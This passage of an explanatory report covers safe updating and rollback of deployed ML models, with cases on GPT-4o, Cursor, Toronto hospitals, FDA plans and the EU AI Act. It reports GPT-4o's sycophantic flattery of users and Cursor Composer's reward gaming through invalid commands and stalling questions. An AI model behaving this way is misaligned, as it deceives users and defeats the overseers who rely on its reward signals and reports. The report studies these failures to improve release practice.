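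The February copy is clean only if the team has the right start date for the attack. A slow attack may have begun long before anything looked wrong. With a CUSUM detector, the last time the sum was at zero gives a rough estimate of when the errors began to rise, but the poisoning could have started earlier. It is safer to keep some old copies for a long time and restore one from further back, although the filter then loses more of what it has legitimately learned.

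Restoring the clean copy isn't enough if the filter then trains on the same data. In the toy model with the larger step size, half of the damage returns within 69 examples. The team has to remove the hostile examples from the retraining data and any replay store. If the detector's reference data came from the same period, the team has to restore that too, or the detector will treat the poisoned data as normal.

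In an experiment from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), ordinary training gave an error rate of 31% when half of the people supplying data were trolls. Removing the trolls' data cut this to 8%, compared with 4% when everyone was honest. The remaining gap came from having less data. The researchers knew who the trolls were, so an operator who has to identify them could expect about 8% at best.

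If the team can't tell which examples are hostile, it may have to discard all the data since 28 February. The filter then loses 20 days of honest data, including the first examples of any new fraud. Labels for payments made after 20 March won't arrive until late April, so investigators would need to label a sample sooner.

A model that adapts at test time can be reset to its original weights, which are clean as long as nobody tampered with the original training. RDumb does this every 1,000 batches, which limits how long one poisoned batch can affect the model. But the model keeps learning from new inputs after each reset, so if the hostile inputs continue, the operator also has to block them or stop adapting.

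## Releasing, approving and undoing an update

A team can undo a bad update only if it has kept an earlier version and knows that version was sound. Both conditions depend on how the team releases updates.

### A release in six steps

For the fraud filter, a careful release goes as follows.

1. Save the new weights with a record of the training data, the code, the decision thresholds and the drift detector's settings. Old weights combined with new thresholds make a system that nobody has tested.
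2. Test the new version on two sets of labelled payments. A fixed set, the same at every release, shows whether the filter has forgotten old tricks. A recent set shows whether it has learned new ones.
3. Run the new version in shadow mode. It receives every live payment and the team records its predictions, but the shop acts only on the current version's.
4. Let the new version decide a small share of payments, such as 1%, then raise the share in stages. Engineers call this a canary release.
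5. Go back to the previous version if a measurement crosses its rollback limit. The team should set the limits before the release, because afterwards it is easy to find excuses for a bad figure.
6. Keep the last good version loaded and supplied with the inputs it expects, so that switching back takes minutes.

Shadow mode doubles the computation but can quickly show which version is better. Suppose the two versions disagree on 100 payments a day. When the two versions agree, both are right or both are wrong, so investigators need to check only the disagreements. If they side with the new version on 65 of the 100, it is very probably better, since two equally good versions would produce a result like that less than once in 500 tries. But shadow mode can't show how people react to the new version, which is much of what a chatbot's team wants to know.

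A canary release exposes people to possible faults, so its size is a compromise between limiting that exposure and detecting faults. At a shop with a million payments a month and a 0.25% error rate, a 1% release covers 10,000 payments a month and produces about 25 errors, give or take five. A rollback limit of 40 errors would seldom cause a needless rollback, but a faulty version with a 0.40% error rate would have only about an even chance of reaching it within a month. With a 10% release and a limit of 300, the same fault would produce about 400 errors and almost certainly trigger a rollback.

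The team learns of those errors 30 days late, so it also needs faster signals. If the new version blocks 2% of payments instead of the usual 1%, a 10% release will show this within a day.

### When updates come every few hours

The table compares a quarterly release with one every five hours.

| | Every quarter | Every five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Time for tests before the next version | Up to 91 days | Under 5 hours |
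| Versions per year | 4 | 1,752 |
| Versions released during a 30-day wait for labels | 0 or 1 | 144 |
| Good updates rejected per year, if tests wrongly reject 1% | 0.04 | 17.5 |

With five-hour updates, automated tests have to do nearly all the checking, because people can't study a model properly in that time. Staff who see a needless rejection every three weeks may also start overruling the tests.

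The last good version is also harder to identify. A fault found after 30 days could have started in any of 144 versions. If one update introduced the fault and all later versions have it, the team can find that update in at most eight tests by testing the middle version and halving the range each time. If the fault grew a little with every update, no single update caused it, and the version from five hours ago is nearly as bad as the current one.

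The team then needs a much older copy, as it does after a slow poisoning attack. Keeping every version for a day, one a day for a month and one a month for a year takes about 47 copies, compared with 1,752 if the team keeps every version for the whole year.

Frequent updates have an advantage if the team catches a fault early, because each update is usually small and undoing it loses only a few hours of learning.

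### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, through several of these steps but still had to withdraw it within days because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes.

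OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

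Before release, the update's scores on stored test questions generally looked good, including those for behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good scores and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

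The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had just been trained to earn good ratings. Better statistics wouldn't have fixed this weakness. A release check should include at least one measure that wasn't used in training.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched the model for two days and decided by Sunday that its behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced some of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first.

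Nearly all users therefore had the faulty model for several days. If OpenAI had kept the release to 10% of users over the weekend, at most about 50 million people would have used it. The slow rollback also shows that restoring a saved copy takes time on a service of this size.

Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could have contributed to the sycophancy. The claim is unconfirmed, but it illustrates why a team should save the prompt with the weights. The same article quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that OpenAI's published model specification already had a section against sycophancy. However, OpenAI had no release test for it.

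OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would add sycophancy tests and treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good.
- In some cases, volunteers would try a new version before its release.
- Expert testing would carry more weight.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

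These are sensible changes, but most of them take people's time. OpenAI had time for them because it had released only five major updates of this kind in about a year. A team that updates its product several times a day couldn't apply them to every update.

### Cursor's updates from live use

The code editor Cursor is such a product. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training it on which suggestions users accept. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

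0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model gains by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

Cursor's learning method for Tab requires data from the version it is updating, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can update the model again. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so one cycle covers at least 25 million.

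The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit came from showing them fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and runs automated tests. If the tests show no significant regression, it releases the new version. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies and response time fell by 10.3%.

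Composer also learned two ways to increase its reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

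Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in simulated training, because real users complain when the work isn't done. They acknowledge that this holds only if the reward captures what users want. In the GPT-4o update, users' own ratings rewarded the fault. Programmers can probably notice a failure more easily, since broken code stops working. But Composer gets its feedback within about an hour, so a security flaw discovered six months later won't affect the reward. Users can also manipulate the feedback they give.

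Cursor measured the gains in its own tests and reported them without margins of error. It didn't report a comparison between five-hour and weekly updates, so the gains don't show that five-hour updates are better.

### Drift-triggered updates in Toronto hospitals

A hospital that predicts whether a patient will die in the next two weeks can't check that prediction within an hour. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, studied a model that makes this prediction every 24 hours from blood tests, imaging reports and administrative data. They used the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. The model was a recurrent neural network, which processes data in time order. They trained it on data up to 2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020,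 so no doctor acted on its predictions.

Deaths are rare, so an error-based detector could take many months to record enough of them, according to the study's 2023 preprint. The study's detector therefore used no labels and compared the distribution of a model's outputs over the latest 14 days with their distribution on earlier data.

Comparing the pandemic period as a whole with earlier data showed no shift, but the 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave. A more sensitive version of one heart test produced no detectable shift at two hospitals. Changes in how often another hospital ordered two blood tests produced a detectable shift, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

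The researchers compared three responses: leaving the model unchanged, updating it at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days, and updating it when the detector fired. Updating when the detector fired worked best. Each update continued training the model on recent data, so the study supports using a detector to time updates, but it didn't test full resets. In the preprint, training data could be up to 60 days old without much loss of performance, which is encouraging for hospitals whose labels arrive late. Training for too long on each update caused forgetting.

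The size of the benefit is doubtful. Subasri and colleagues report that triggered updates raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with the unchanged model. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing. Yet the model's AUC for different groups of diagnoses ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, so the 0.44 may be a misprint. The researchers also seem to have tuned the detector and the updates on the same period they used for the comparison, which would favour the triggered strategy.

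The preprint also used "harmful" loosely. It applied the term to any statistically significant shift, including one in patients aged 45 to 64 that didn't lower the AUC.

### Approval in advance in the United States

If this model were a medical device on the American market, its manufacturer might need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change it. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for a set of future changes when it applies to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance, and it recommends three parts:

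- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each. The changes must stay within the device's intended use and, according to Healthcare Dive, should be specific and testable. The manufacturer should state which changes will happen automatically. StarFish Medical, a consultancy, says the guidance covers both automatic updates ("continuous learning") and updates that people supervise.

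A plan for a model like Toronto's might let the manufacturer retrain the model on the latest 60 days of labelled data whenever the drift detector fires. The manufacturer would release the new version only if its AUC on a fixed test set was no more than 0.01 below the old version's, overall and in each age group. Otherwise, it would keep the old version. These limits are invented, but they show how similar a plan can be to an ordinary release procedure.

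Such plans suit retraining, whether triggered by a schedule or a detector, because the manufacturer can specify the method and tests in advance. They can also cover continuous adaptation, but the manufacturer then has to show that versions that don't yet exist will be safe. This would be especially hard for test-time adaptation, which has no labels for testing each update. A plan helps least after an unforeseen change. If a new disease means that the model needs another blood test as an input, the plan probably won't cover it. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) confirms that some changes still require a new application.

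A plan could also let a device adapt to each hospital, as the FDA suggested when it published the draft guidance. The Toronto results give some support for this, since fine-tuning for the type of hospital improved predictions at six of the seven sites.

The approach is spreading, and regulators are still working out how to treat newer systems. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for change control plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for advice on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. It received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as divided.

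### Systems that keep learning under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is broadly a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance, or one that alters its intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change can take on the provider's duties.

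Under Article 43 of the Act, as published in 2024, changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Much like the American plans, this exception makes scheduled or triggered retraining easier than open-ended adaptation, because a provider can more easily describe the results in advance. Restoring an assessed version should also be simpler than building a new one from scratch.

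The scope of the exception is still unclear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that regularly retrains a job-screening system on the latest twelve months of applications. The data is of the same kind as before, but accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups, so even this routine retraining is a borderline case. CERRE also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and that a broader one leaves fewer changes to reassess later. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

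Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data a system later learns from.

Suppose that 30% of patients with certain test results die without extra care, but only 10% die with it. If a model flags these patients and staff give them extra care, the records will show a 10% death rate. A model retrained on those records will estimate the risk at 10% and may stop flagging such patients. Detect-and-reset has the same problem, because an error-based detector would raise an alarm when the old model's risk estimates exceeded the recorded death rate. Recording which patients received extra care, and including this in the model's training, would help under either strategy. Leaving the model unchanged avoids the problem, but the model then becomes out of date.

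These rules don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and according to the law firm Cooley, the amendments took effect on 27 July. Under the new dates in the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Annex III covers credit scoring but exempts the detection of financial fraud, so the lending models described earlier would probably be high-risk and the fraud filter would not.

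Assessing each system separately can miss harm that arises when one system uses another's output. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery, and another company's system uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first company recalibrates its model on newer patients, under a plan it declared in advance, and its predictions improve. But the ward system now receives scores on a different scale from the ones its developer tested it with, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. Before the release, the hospital could check for this by running the new scores through a copy of the ward system in shadow mode and comparing its alarms with those of the live system.
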